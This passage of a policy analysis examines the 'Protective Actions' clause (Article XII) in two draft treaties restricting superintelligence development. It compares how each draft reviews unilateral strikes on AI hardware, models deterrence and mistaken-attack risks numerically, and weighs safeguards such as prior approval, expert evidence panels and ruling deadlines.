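Article XII of both drafts lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a state or another actor, inside or outside the agreement. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The party taking them may not use them to annex territory or change a government, and it must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why and when it will stop. In the book draft,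 states that have withdrawn from the treaty remain possible targets.

The two texts of Article XII are nearly identical, but the councils that apply it are not.

| | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to act | "Credible evidence" | The same |
| Prior approval | None | None |
| Review afterwards | Council of 15, with a report to the conference of all parties | Council of the United States and China |
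| Vote to find an action unjustified | Majority | Consensus |
| What ends the action | The agency certifies that the activity has stopped, the target gives up or destroys the hardware, or the attacker decides that the threat is over | The same, but the coalition certifies |

If the United States wrongly bombed a Chinese data centre, the book draft's council could rule against it by majority. Under the November draft, a ruling that the attack was unjustified would need the United States' own agreement. The United States could probably also veto a certificate that the Chinese activity had stopped, and so preserve the legal basis for its attack. Neither draft mentions compensation for a mistaken attack.

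The standard of evidence is low. Article X requires "credible information" before a challenge inspection, and Article XII requires "credible evidence" before an air strike. In the earlier example, an inspection required a 10% probability of violation, and military force required 95%. Article II's presumption of intent makes an attack even easier to justify. A company that slightly exceeded 10^24 FLOP could fall under Article XII, although the proportionality requirement should protect it from drastic action.

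Article XII also calls for parties to try sanctions or the Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Each government would judge for itself whether a situation is time-sensitive, and since 10,000 chips can complete a forbidden run in about three days, it could describe almost any suspected run that way.

Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave all this unsaid, as many agreements do. They prefer an explicit clause because they consider the threat essential to deterrence, and because a written rule can limit abuse. They also hope that deadlines of hours and days for answering complaints will let parties wait for a ruling before they attack. Their precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010.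 These cases show that states do take such action, but the bombing in Iraq and Iran also led to inspectors losing most of their access.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is a closer but discouraging precedent for a written clause that lets states act alone. It let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" alone if they could not agree on a joint response, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked it in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. The junta fell within days, but Turkish troops later advanced much further and are still in northern Cyprus. The treaty gave no one the authority to rule on whether Turkey had exceeded its rights.

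Article XII forbids parties from treating a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliating against it. This might calm third countries, but the state under attack will decide for itself whether the action was proper. If that state is a nuclear power, its military probably won't wait for the council's review before responding. The clause can't bind states that never joined the agreement, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Such an attack would therefore need a legal basis outside Article XII.

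### Does the clause deter or invite error?

Article XII can strengthen deterrence because a violator has to worry about every capable state, not just the council. In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, punishment had to be more than 25% likely to deter the state, so a council that responds to 20% of violations would not deter it by itself. But Article XII also gives every state a chance to attack an innocent party, which makes compliance less attractive.

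If five states can each act alone, and each has a 5% chance of attacking a compliant party by mistake, that party faces a 23% risk of punishment. To deter it from violating the agreement, the chance of a response to a real violation must then be more than 42%. The table leaves the council out.

| Chance that each state responds to a real violation | Chance that at least one does | Needed to deter | Decision |
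|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | 42% | Cheat |
| 15% | 56% | 42% | Comply |

The clause's usefulness depends on how well states can tell violators from innocent parties. If they are only slightly more likely to attack a violator, the clause fails to deter cheating and still exposes honest members to a 23% risk of being attacked. Good monitoring could make the clause useful, though it would also make the council's decisions easier.

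Under the November draft, after a Chinese veto the United States could still block training runs and chip deliveries, but it would have few other options between doing nothing and acting under Article XII. A right to inspect would reduce the pressure to act under that article. Without one, the veto meant to protect China could make an American attack more likely.

### What would persuade a government to wait?

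Requiring approval before an attack is the most direct safeguard. If the evidence is independent, requiring a majority of five cuts the risk of a mistaken attack from 23% to 0.1%. The book draft's council can already recommend Protective Actions, so making its consent compulsory for military force would be a small change. Each party could still take milder steps on its own, such as stopping chip deliveries. Under the November draft, the same rule would require the accused power to consent to an attack on itself, which it would never do, and the other power would ignore the rule when it felt threatened.

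The parties could also vote before any dispute arises to authorise a particular measure for a particular event, such as cutting off chip supplies to a country that keeps inspectors out for more than 24 hours. A government might accept this more easily while it doesn't know whether it will be the accuser or the accused. But few governments would agree in advance to air strikes on their own territory.

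The treaty could make sharing evidence less politically risky by requiring an attacker to show it to a small panel of technical experts before it attacks, or within a few days in an emergency. Expert review can correct a government that is honestly mistaken, but it can't stop one that has decided to attack for other reasons. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. A month later the agency told the Security Council that they were forgeries, but the United States still invaded Iraq less than two weeks afterwards.

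A deadline for the council's ruling would address the fear that it will decide too late. The 2,000 chips in the undeclared building would need about 15 days to finish a forbidden run. If the council had to rule within four days and sabotage took two, the United States could wait for the ruling and still act alone with nine days to spare, so waiting would do little harm. With 10,000 chips, the run would finish before the deadline, so the rule works only if the parties also keep unmonitored clusters small.

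The treaty would have to say what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling. If the accuser then regains the right to attack, a government that wants to attack has a reason to prevent a ruling. The United States could easily do this under the November draft, because the council can't clear China without American consent. A safer default would be to pause the suspected chips and permit force only if independent experts confirm that the chips are still running. The accuser might still attack, but a pause would be faster than a ruling and less dangerous than an attack.

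An ally can sometimes restrain a government better than any council. CBS News' *Live Updates* cites a December 2026 Associated Press report that Netanyahu was a "step away" from ordering new attacks on Iran but held off when he failed to get American support. Netanyahu's office called the report "total fake news". If the report is accurate, the refusal worked because Israel depends on American help. A treaty could use such dependence by forbidding parties to lend bases, airspace or intelligence to an unauthorised attack. This might hold back a middle-sized power. But the United States and China, which would have the most reason to use Article XII against each other, could sabotage a data centre without anyone's help.
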